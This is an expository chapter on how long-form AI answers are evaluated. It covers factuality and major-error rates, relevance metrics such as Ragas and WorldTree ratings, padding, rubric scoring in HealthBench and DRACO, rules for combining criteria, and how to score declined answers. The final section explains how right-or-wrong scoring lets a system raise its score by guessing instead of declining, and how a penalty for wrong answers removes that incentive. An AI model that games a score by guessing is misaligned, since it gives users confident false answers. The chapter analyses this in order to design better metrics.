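Claim-level scores usually treat all errors alike. A wrong middle name in a biography lowers the score as much as a false accusation of murder. Evaluators can report serious errors separately, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers answers to the kinds of questions ChatGPT users ask, with web search available.

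| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims but a slightly larger share of answers with a major error. The size of the gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking also depends on the measure. The share of wrong claims was nearly three times as high for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was more than four times as high.

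OpenAI also tested its models on the questions from LongFact, the dataset made for SAFE, and on FActScore's biographies. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the error rates of seven models ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, but from 3.7% to 37.7% on biographies. A model that is reliable on general subjects may therefore still invent facts about people. The rates for biographies were much lower when the models could search the web, ranging from 1.0% to 5.7% for the five of these models included in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

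Later figures come from a revised test. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. Because an answer contains several claims, a low error rate per claim can still leave a noticeable share of answers with a mistake. On the same test, GPT-5 Thinking's rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. Its rates on the earlier test, in August 2025, were 4.5% and 4.8%, so models can be meaningfully compared only within the same test.

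By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its approach again. The contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list a single test under hallucinations, on cases that users had flagged. Unlike a plain count of claims, flagged cases show which errors bothered users, but they miss errors that users did not notice.

Another possible response is to weight claims by importance, which *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes for recall. As with weighted nuggets, someone then has to decide which claims are important. A date of birth may be a minor detail to most readers but essential to a genealogist.

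### True claims that mislead

An answer can mislead a reader even if every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It accurately reports that she was queen, that her father's annulment of his marriage put her status in doubt, that she was excluded from the succession and that her half-brother became king. It doesn't explain how she returned to the succession and took the throne. A high K would lower the biography's score because it is short, but the system could raise the score by adding any other true facts, such as the names of her relatives. A nugget list that included her return to the succession would catch the omission.

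Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also remove the part that is doubtful. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation does not show that the win strengthened it. VeriScore therefore keeps the sentence whole, but search results rarely mention such a connection directly, so the claim is likely to be marked unsupported even if it is true.

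Accuracy is hardest to measure when the text implies a false statement without making it. Suppose a biography says in one sentence that Anna Berg took over a dye factory in 1970, and in the next that the factory went bankrupt in 1971. Both claims are true, but the factory was already insolvent when Berg arrived. Many readers will conclude that Berg ruined it. ElementCheck keeps sentences whole, but this does not help because the implication comes from two sentences together.

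An evaluator could add "Berg caused the bankruptcy" to the list of claims and mark it unsupported. But not every reader will draw that conclusion, so evaluators may disagree about whether to include it. Min and colleagues accept this limit and warn that FActScore may not suit subtle writing that deceives by implication.

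## How is relevance measured in explanations?

An explanation can be accurate in every claim and still not answer the question. Suppose someone asks, "Why does cutting down trees cause soil erosion?" and a system replies, "Soil erosion is a problem in many countries. People cut down trees for timber and farmland. Eroded soil can fill rivers with mud." All three sentences are true, but none explains how losing trees leads to erosion.

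"Relevant" can mean three things. An answer is *on topic* if it is about the subject of the question, *responsive* if it addresses what the question asks, and *concise* if it contains nothing superfluous. The reply about erosion is on topic but neither responsive nor concise. Suppose the system added, "Tree roots hold soil in place, so wind and rain carry it away more easily once the trees are gone." The reply would be responsive, but three of its four sentences would still be superfluous.

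Rating scales often mix these meanings. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), two evaluators scored answers about a telecommunications business from 1 to 5. An off-topic answer gets 1 and a false answer gets 2. A factual answer gets 4 if it contains too much unimportant information or lacks useful information, so a developer who sees a 4 cannot tell whether to shorten the answer or add to it.

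### Rating one fact at a time

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measures relevance in explanations made up of individual facts. It uses WorldTree, a collection of 4,400 school science questions and about 9,000 one-sentence facts. Each question has a reference explanation of why its answer is correct, with six facts on average.

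Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million ratings. Two language models therefore each picked the 20 facts most likely to be relevant to a question, and the researchers added any facts from the reference explanation that both models had missed. The lists averaged 29 facts. Two science teachers rated each fact from 0 to 3. The table shows some of their ratings for a question whose answer is that sulphur pollution from fossil fuels contributes to acid rain.

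| Fact | Rating | In the reference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels releases sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere | 3 (core) | Yes |
| Emitting sulphur dioxide causes acid rain | 3 (core) | Yes |
| Emission means adding something to the atmosphere | 2 (important) | Yes |
| Burning fossil fuels causes pollution | 2 (important) | No |
| Acid rain harms water quality | 1 (extra detail) | No |
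| Coal is a fossil fuel | 1 (extra detail) | No |
| The air contains carbon dioxide | 0 (irrelevant) | No |

Jansen and colleagues scored a system's explanation with three formulas:

relevance = facts in the explanation rated above 0 / all facts in the explanation

completeness = reference facts in the explanation / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × relevance × completeness / (relevance + completeness)

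(The paper prints the last formula without the 2, but its results include it.)

Suppose a system's explanation consists of the two core facts plus the facts about water quality and carbon dioxide. Its relevance is 3/4. If the reference explanation contains only the three facts marked "yes", completeness is 2/3 and F1 is 0.71.

The fact about water quality counts as relevant, even though it describes an effect of acid rain and the question is about the cause. Counting every rating above 0 is therefore nearly the same as checking whether a fact is on topic. If only core and important facts counted, relevance would fall to 2/4, which better reflects how much of the explanation a reader needs.

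The original rule was also lenient because the researchers averaged the two teachers' ratings and rounded up, so a fact that one teacher rated 0 and the other rated 1 counted as relevant. The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, and most disagreements were by a single point. Some teachers preferred detailed explanations and others preferred minimal ones.

The threshold for relevance can change which system does best. In another test, systems ranked the facts for each question and scored higher if the relevant ones came near the top. When extra details counted as relevant, the model RoBERTa beat TFR-BERT by 0.68 to 0.58. When only core and important facts counted, TFR-BERT won by 0.63 to 0.61.

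### How much the automatic scores missed

A reference explanation contains only some of the facts that could explain an answer. The teachers found about 18 more relevant facts per question, about 10 of them core or important. For a question about clearing trees, the reference explanation included the facts that roots are an "inhibitor" of erosion and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One system gave a more direct explanation, that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that clearing a forest means cutting down trees. Although this explanation was strong, automatic scoring treated it as neither relevant nor complete because it shared no facts with the reference.

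Adding the teachers' ratings improved automatic scoring, but not enough. Jansen and colleagues compared automatic scores with expert judgments on 50 questions, using three systems whose explanations averaged eight facts. Under the automatic method, an explanation was complete if it contained every reference fact that the teachers had rated core or important. The experts instead judged whether the facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

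| System | Relevance: automatic | Relevance: experts | Complete: automatic | Complete: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-UnifiedQA, which writes its own facts | 0.53 | 0.82 | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT, which returns the eight top-ranked facts | 0.72 | 0.93 | 36% | 72% |
| Schema model, which fills in templates | 0.74 | 0.79 | 21% | 44% |

Automatic scoring understated relevance by 5 to 29 percentage points and completeness by 23 to 36. The gap in relevance came from facts outside the teachers' lists, which automatic scoring counted as irrelevant. There were 327 of these, or about two per explanation.

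The errors also made the schema model look better than T5-UnifiedQA. With completeness scored as all or nothing, the schema model had an automatic F1 of 0.33 and T5-UnifiedQA had 0.17, but both scored 0.57 when experts did the judging.

The expert figures could also be biased, because one of the researchers made the initial completeness judgments. A science teacher checked those judgments and agreed with 89% of them, so bias probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

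Collecting more ratings would not entirely solve the problem, because the teachers found it difficult to rate a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation. For example, "Coal is a fossil fuel" is useful in an explanation that mentions coal-fired power stations, but not in one that never mentions coal.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Ragas, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, measures relevance without a reference explanation or human ratings. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines a relevant answer as one that addresses the question directly and appropriately. To test this, a language model reads only the answer and writes questions that the answer would fit. If these resemble the real question, the answer probably addresses it.

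To compare the questions, a second model converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* generated questions, and s₁ to sₙ as their similarities to the real question, the score is

answer relevance = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The toolkit's documentation, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, gives three as the default number of questions. Its example pairs the question "Where is France and what is its capital?" with the answer "France is in western Europe." From this answer, a model might generate "In which part of Europe is France located?" and two similar questions, none of which mentions a capital. If their similarities to the real question were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 (invented figures), the score would be 0.75. An answer that also named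 Paris would probably lead to questions about both the location and the capital, and so to a higher score.

The method can detect this omission because the question names both things it asks for, but a "why" question doesn't list the parts of a good answer. Suppose a system replies, "Cutting down trees causes soil erosion because roots no longer hold the soil." This leaves out the leaves and branches that shelter the ground from heavy rain, but a model would still generate something close to the original question from it. The model would also generate a similar question from the false answer "Cutting down trees causes soil erosion because roots produce new soil."

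In another example from the documentation, the correct answer to "When was the first super bowl?", January 15, 1967, scores 0.92. Changing the year to 1977 would probably change the score little, because the answer would still fit the same question. Es and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of the measure, so an evaluator has to check it separately. They did intend the measure to penalize incomplete answers, but it may often fail to do so for explanations.

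A measure based on similarity to the question can also give a low score to the right response. *ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studied a telephone assistant for patients recovering from cataract surgery. The assistant should decline to say whether stomach cramps and vomiting are normal, because the question is outside its scope, but similarity to the question does not capture whether declining was correct. The version of the Ragas measure that Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built for *ragR* gives "I don't know" a score of zero. *ASTRID* proposes a separate yes-or-no mark for whether the system was right to refuse.

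### Does the score agree with people?

Es and colleagues tested their measure on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, and human annotators chose the more relevant of the two. The measure matched their choice 78% of the time. When ChatGPT was instead asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, its scores matched their choice 52% of the time, little better than guessing. The test may have favoured Ragas, because deliberate omissions may be easier to spot than the accidental omissions of a real system.

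Rehman and colleagues tested their version on 90 answers drawn from an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two people rated each answer as fully relevant (1), partially relevant (0.5) or not relevant (0), and the researchers rounded the automatic scores to the nearest of these values. The rounded scores matched the human ratings for 80% to 90% of the answers, depending on the source.

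Both people rated all 60 answers from the textbook and the policy brief as fully relevant. A program that gave every answer a 1 would have matched them perfectly, while the Ragas-style score agreed with them on 90% of the textbook answers and 80% of the policy brief answers. For *Alice*, people marked down a few answers, but the Ragas-style program mostly marked down different ones. The weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. The test included too few poor answers to show whether the score can identify them.

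*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) applied the Ragas measure to articles that three versions of a system had written from videos. The measure's average tau with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.09, while BERTScore, which compares an article with a human-written one, reached 0.69. The comparison puts Ragas at a disadvantage, because the human ratings also covered accuracy, coherence and fluency, and BERTScore was computed against good reference articles. Still, developers should not use the Ragas score as a measure of overall quality.

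*RAGXplain* (2025) reports a better result for another relevance score, with a tau of 0.65 on 100 records. This score appears to come from a model's direct judgment, not from generated questions. The annotators used the model's prompts as their instructions, which may have increased their agreement with the model.

Even a high correlation can mislead if the test includes only one system. Brabant gives the example of a measure that estimates a question's difficulty and ignores the answer. Its scores would correlate with human ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers, yet it would give every system the same score. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare different answers to the same question, as Es and colleagues did.

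### Measuring padding

The Ragas documentation says that the measure penalizes unnecessary details, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats this. The original test provides no evidence for this claim, because Es and colleagues made the weaker answers incomplete rather than padded. If a padded answer contains a clear response, a model may generate the right question from that response and ignore the rest.

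A length rule penalizes padding more directly. TREC's allowance of 100 characters per nugget is one such rule. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses another, for requests where a short answer is best. It compares the length of an answer, *L*, with the length of a minimal answer that would be sufficient, *B*, both in characters:

excess length = L − B, or 0 if L is less than B

In the erosion example, the 98-character sentence about roots could serve as the minimal answer. The four-sentence reply has 228 characters, so its excess length is 130. The original reply has 129 characters, an excess of only 31, so it scores better on this measure even though it never mentions roots and doesn't answer the question. A length rule therefore needs a separate check that the reply answers the question.

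The share of useful sentences handles this case correctly, giving 1/4 for the reply that mentions roots and 0/3 for the one that does not. Es and colleagues use the same kind of fraction to measure how much of a retrieved passage is needed to answer a question. Of the three qualities they tested, this was the hardest for ChatGPT to judge. ChatGPT agreed with people 70% of the time and often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences in long passages.

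Counting sentences also misses padding within a sentence. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts highlighted the exact words at fault, considering one aspect of quality at a time. An evaluator could measure padding as the share of the text that experts highlight as superfluous. *ConCISE* (2025) instead uses a language model to summarise an answer and remove words from it. An answer that can lose many words and keep its meaning is wordy. This method doesn't require a reference answer, but a summary may keep an irrelevant fact if the original states it briefly.

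Evaluators can also rate conciseness on a scale, as long as they don't confuse it with brevity. The instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describe a short response that says little as "empty, not concise", and don't count a long response as verbose if it is full of useful content. The top marks go to responses in which every sentence contributes something.

An explanation can be judged complete even if it contains unnecessary facts. One question was which object produces waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer was a light bulb. The schema model's explanation correctly stated that light is a wave and that electromagnetic waves can cross a vacuum, but it added that a light bulb is part of a lamp and helps people see in the dark. The experts judged it complete because Jansen and colleagues did not measure succinctness.

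Shorter answers may seem more relevant to readers, although the evidence is weak. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of a chatbot that answered patients' questions before they consented to treatment, ChatGPT gave shorter answers when it could use a prepared document. These answers were rated higher for relevance, but also for accuracy and completeness, so the document may have improved the ratings by supplying better information rather than by making the answers shorter.

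Background can be useful, as Diekema and colleagues pointed out about the students who used KAAS. "Coal is a fossil fuel" may help a ten-year-old see what power stations have to do with acid rain, but a chemist doesn't need it. An evaluator could therefore count extra details as useful when the reader is a learner, and only core and important facts when the reader is an expert. Even for a learner, background has to help with the question asked. Knowing that people cut down trees for timber, for example, does not help anyone understand why the soil washes away.

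## How do several criteria become one score, for example for a comparison?

Measuring completeness, accuracy and relevance gives an evaluator three scores for each answer, but the evaluator often needs a single score to choose between systems or check whether a change has helped. Questions that ask for a comparison raise a further problem, because an answer can score well on all three measures by describing each option separately, without comparing them.

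A good comparison judges every option by the same standards. Suppose a user asks how hard graphite-epoxies are to shape compared with alloys or ceramics. If the answer says that graphite-epoxies need expensive ovens and that ceramics tend to crack, the reader still cannot tell which is harder to shape. A good comparison also gives every option enough attention and reaches a conclusion that follows from its facts. If an answer lists only difficulties with graphite-epoxies and then calls them the easiest material to shape, its conclusion does not follow, even if every fact is true.

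Averages can hide a neglected option. Suppose an evaluator scores completeness separately for each material. An answer with 0.9 for graphite-epoxies, 0.9 for alloys and 0 for ceramics averages 0.6, the same as an answer with 0.6 for each. If the evaluator takes the lowest score instead of the average, the first answer gets 0 and the second 0.6.

### A rubric for the graphite-epoxy question

A rubric is a written list of criteria for one question, usually with points for each. Diekema and colleagues wanted finer scores for comparisons but did not write a rubric. One for the graphite-epoxy question might look like this, with invented points:

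| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains how manufacturers shape graphite-epoxies | +4 |
| Explains how manufacturers shape alloys | +4 |
| Explains how manufacturers shape ceramics | +4 |
| Judges all three materials by the same standards, such as equipment, time and cracking | +5 |
| Ranks all three by difficulty, for reasons given in the answer | +5 |
| Points out that some alloys and ceramics are harder to shape than others | +3 |
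| Makes a false statement about a material | −6 |
| Spends over a quarter of its length on other matters, such as price | −3 |

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes. The score is the total points for all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points, here 25.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate paragraphs with no comparison | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 0.48 |
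| A careful comparison of graphite-epoxies and alloys that omits ceramics | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.32 |
| A full comparison and ranking, with a false claim that nobody can weld aluminium alloys | 12 + 5 + 5 − 6 = 16 | 0.64 |

The careful comparison of two materials scores lowest because this rubric gives no credit for comparing only two of the three. A student choosing between graphite-epoxy and an alloy would probably prefer that comparison to the three separate paragraphs. An evaluator who agrees could divide the five points for common standards among the pairs of materials.

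### HealthBench and its negative points

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of answers in 5,000 health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) identifies the original judge as GPT-4.1.

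Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the formula as

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

They then raise any negative score to 0. In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who has a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure despite treatment with the missing clotting factor. The answer came from DR. INFO, a medical assistant they had built at the company Synduct.

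| Criterion | Possible points | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which becomes 0. If the answer had opened with the call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The omission lowers the total by 20 points because two criteria cover it, so emergency help has more weight than either criterion gives it alone.

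Every criterion also has one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Evaluators can therefore report a score for each label, but the labels overlap. For example, one criterion that Ravichandran and colleagues list under accuracy requires a "factually correct and safe, complete response", so an answer could fail it by leaving something out.

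On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, DR. INFO scored 0.68 in February 2026, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2. DR. INFO's makers ran the test, so the lead needs independent confirmation. A developer learns more from DR. INFO's scores on individual labels, which were 0.73 for accuracy but only 0.58 for completeness.

By November 2026, HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical tests into an index, reports dropping HealthBench for this reason after running eight models on it. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

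In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the following scores on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI ran all the tests itself.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

When HealthBench Professional came out in April 2026, physicians' written answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The best system at the time scored 59.0. An answer loses points for every listed item it leaves out as well as for errors, so the physicians' score does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong.

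### DRACO and the size of a penalty

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, applies similar rubrics to "deep research" systems, which search for many sources and write a long report. Its 100 tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's system, mostly ones that had left the user dissatisfied. A language model rewrote them, often adding a comparison. For example, a question about the pay of Google's chief executive became one about Google, Meta and Apple.

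Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics with help from a language model. If Perplexity's system scored above 90% on a task, the expert had to revise it, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. The final rubrics average 39 criteria each:

| Label | Share of criteria | Range of points |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 52% | −500 to +20 |
| Breadth and depth, which includes completeness | 22% | −100 to +10 |
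| Presentation, which includes objectivity | 14% | −50 to +20 |
| Citations | 12% | −150 to +10 |

The formula is the same as HealthBench's, and each report's score must be between 0 and 100%. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), *ResearchRubrics*, another test of research reports, also divides by the positive points and subtracts penalties.

The largest penalties, from −50 to −500, are for harmful medical content. Offsetting a penalty of 500 would take 25 accuracy criteria at the maximum of 20 points each, so a single dangerous recommendation will usually reduce the score to 0. Outside medicine, penalties typically range from −10 to −25, and a good report can receive several and still score above 0.

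*DRACO* also reports a *pass rate*, which doesn't use the points. It is the number of positive criteria met plus the number of negative criteria avoided, divided by the total number of criteria. The full comparison of graphite-epoxies, alloys and ceramics met five of six positive criteria and avoided one of two negative ones, so its pass rate is 6/8, or 0.75, compared with a score of 0.64. A blank answer would get 2/8 because it avoids both negative criteria.

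The two measures sometimes rank systems differently. Perplexity's system ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In medicine, the version with Opus 4.6 scored 80.5% and the version with Opus 4.5 scored 73.6%, but both had a pass rate of 79.2%. They satisfied equally many criteria, but those satisfied by the Opus 4.6 version carried more weight. In law, Claude Opus 4.6 without Perplexity's system scored higher than Perplexity with Opus 4.5 (88.6% to 86.0%) but had a lower pass rate (87.9% to 89.4%). Each subject had only six tasks, so one or two reports could account for these differences.

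Every system tested scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower on the 16 shopping and product comparison tasks than it did overall. The best score on these tasks was 64.7%, from a system that scored 70.5% overall. The tasks also required many facts about products, so the lower scores don't show that the systems were bad at comparing.

### How far down can a score go?

Raising negative scores to 0 before averaging can change which system does better. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on one question and −0.5 on another, where it gave harmful advice. A second system scores 0.6 and 0.2. If the evaluator raises the negative score to 0 before averaging, the first system wins by 0.45 to 0.40. If the evaluator averages first, the second wins by 0.40 to 0.20. HealthBench Professional averages first, so penalties for a harmful answer still lower a system's overall score when they exceed the points earned on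 that question.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, also kept negative scores when they reused the DRACO rubrics. They replaced the yes-or-no decisions with grades from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). In their example, an answer gets a grade of 4 on a criterion worth 10 points, 2 on one worth 5, and 3 on a mistake worth −10:

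score = (10 × 4 + 5 × 2 − 10 × 3) / (4 × 15) = 20/60 = 33.3%

Under the original rule, a judge would have to decide whether a grade of 2 was enough to meet the criterion. Assuming the judge counted the mistake as made, the score would be 5/15, or 33.3%, if it was and 0 if it was not. Grades avoid such jumps but require finer judgments, which people and models may not make reliably.

In Wu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.6%. Perplexity's best system also scored 70.5% in the original test, but the two results are not directly comparable because the newer test used a different scoring rule and a different judge, and its models could not search the web.

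### The combination rule is a choice of values

Suppose an evaluator has already scored two answers to the same question:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

X is mostly true and to the point but leaves out half of what a good answer needs. Y covers more and contains more errors. Which one is better depends on the rule for combining the scores:

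| Rule | X | Y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.767 | 0.767 | Tie |
| Double weight on accuracy | 0.800 | 0.750 | X |
| Double weight on completeness | 0.700 | 0.775 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 0.711 | 0.764 | Y |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.5 | 0.7 | Y |
| Accuracy must be at least 0.8 | Admitted | Rejected | X |

A weighted average lets a gain in one criterion offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. If accuracy has twice the weight of completeness, a gain of 0.2 in completeness offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, however inaccurate the answer already is.

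The harmonic mean makes low scores more expensive. For three scores *a*, *c* and *r*, it is

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/c + 1/r)

The F-measure at β = 1 is likewise the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In H, how much a gain in one criterion counts relative to another depends on the current scores. For X, a small gain in completeness raises H about 3.2 times as much as an equal gain in accuracy, because (0.9/0.5)² ≈ 3.2. H therefore favours balanced answers, which makes sense if an answer needs all three qualities to be of any use, but less so if the reader can easily look up what is missing.

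With a floor, such as the minimum of 0.8 for accuracy, high scores on other criteria can't make up for a score below that level. This suits questions where an error could injure someone. *InclusionMed* sets a very strict floor in a test where models diagnose 312 published hospital cases. An answer counts only if the main diagnosis is correct and the answer makes no unsupported claims about the diagnosis. The drawback is that a nearly perfect answer gets 0, the same score as a hopeless one.

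Floors also magnify small measurement errors. An automatic score that is about 10 percentage points too low, as one version of FActScore was for PerplexityAI, would put a system with a true accuracy of 0.85 below a floor of 0.8. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having people recheck any answer or system that scores close to the floor.

A criterion's actual influence on the combined score may differ from its assigned weight. If every system scores between 0.90 and 0.92 for relevance but accuracy scores range from 0.4 to 0.9, accuracy will largely determine the ranking, and doubling the weight of relevance will hardly change it. In a rubric, the number of criteria for each dimension also matters. More than half of the *DRACO* criteria concern accuracy, so accuracy dominates the pass rate even though every criterion counts equally. Similarly, splitting the four-point criterion "explains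 how manufacturers shape ceramics" into two four-point criteria would double the importance of ceramics.

### Who should set the weights?

The person asking knows what the answer is for, and so which criteria matter most. An engineer choosing a material for a heat shield may want to require a minimum accuracy score, while a student new to the subject may care more about completeness. If nothing is known about the person asking, equal weights are a reasonable start, because completeness, relevance and correctness were related to usefulness about equally strongly in Cambazoglu and colleagues' study.

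But askers are poor judges of dangers they don't know about. Someone who has never heard that aspirin can cause bleeding will give that warning no weight. Experts should therefore set the penalties and floors for harmful errors, as physicians did for HealthBench. The asker's purpose can determine the remaining weights, if each test question describes that purpose, as Diekema and colleagues suggested.

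Another approach is to base the weights on the work people do. The *Healthcare & Medical Index*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, selects tests to match common tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. This gives the weights a basis outside the evaluator's opinion, but how common a task is may be a poor guide to how much a mistake in it matters. For example, a clinic may write hundreds of routine notes for every emergency it handles.

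Evaluators sometimes weight all criteria equally to avoid deciding how much each one matters. *DRACO* describes its pass rate as less sensitive to subjective choices of weights, and the pass rate indeed doesn't depend on how many points each criterion is given. But equal weighting is also a judgment of importance, and few doctors would defend counting a dangerous medical recommendation the same as a formatting error.

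Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the scores, because someone who has seen the scores of X and Y can choose weights that make either one win. The risk is greater when a company builds a test and enters its own systems, as OpenAI and Perplexity both did. Perplexity's systems took the top two places in its test. That is not evidence of bias, and revising the tasks its system did well on would have tended to lower its scores. Publishing the criteria and weights, as Perplexity did, lets others recalculate the result.

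An evaluator can also report how much the weights would have to change for a different system to win. *InclusionMed* gives each of its five tests a weight of 20%. Two of the tests measure reasoning and three measure "agency", the ability to carry out tasks, so reasoning counts for 40% of the total. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 49.1, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 45.1 despite having the best reasoning score. Based on the published averages, GPT-6 Astra would come first only if reasoning counted for more than about 72% of the total. A modest change in the weights could therefore leave it in fourth place, but would be enough to reorder the top three, which were only 0.2 points apart.

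### When to publish separate scores

If one answer is at least as good as another on every quality and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The weights can change the ranking only when each answer is better on some quality, as with X and Y. In that case, a reader with different priorities needs the score for each quality, which a combined score doesn't show.

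The two versions of Perplexity's system are a real example. The table gives their scores from *DRACO*, and those of two rivals, in per cent.

| System | Accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
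| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 | 59.0 |

The version with Opus 4.6 was better overall, but the older version was better for readers who wanted broad coverage. Claude Opus 4.6 was also slightly ahead of Gemini overall. If the four labels had counted equally, Gemini would have led by 63.4 to 61.3, mostly because of its presentation.

Separate scores are especially important when a weakness could cause harm. *InclusionMed* breaks down the HealthBench Professional results of ten leading models by the type of expertise required. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on medical understanding, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 60.6, but 21.0 on safety and ethics, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 48.4. A hospital that saw only the medical understanding scores, or an average dominated by them, might consider the two models interchangeable.

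Averages over many answers can also hide occasional bad ones. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower and models remained unreliable in emergencies. An evaluator can show this by publishing both the average and the share of answers that score below a set minimum.

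A single score is still useful when somebody has to make a decision, such as whether to release a new version. The evaluator can publish it with the score for each criterion, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### What is a declined answer worth?

When a system declines to answer, the evaluator has to decide how to count that. FActScore leaves declined requests out of the average, which lets a system improve its score by declining the hard ones. If they count as wrong, the system can improve its score by guessing instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument about right-or-wrong marking, where a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

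Suppose a system knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it declines to answer the questions it doesn't know, it will get 60 right and none wrong. A score that counts only correct answers therefore favours guessing, by about 64 to 60, even though guessing gives users about 36 false answers.

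A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a declined one 0, and a wrong one −*k*. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than k / (1 + k). An evaluator who wants systems to answer only when they are more than *t* sure should therefore set

k = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if more than this sure | Penalty for a wrong answer |
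|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a penalty of 1, the system that guesses scores 64 − 36 = 28, and the one that declines scores 60. The right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, so choosing it is another value judgment. The test instructions should state the penalty, because it determines how much confidence an answer needs. The system must also be able to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. If it assigns 90% confidence to every answer, it will keep guessing even under a penalty of 3.

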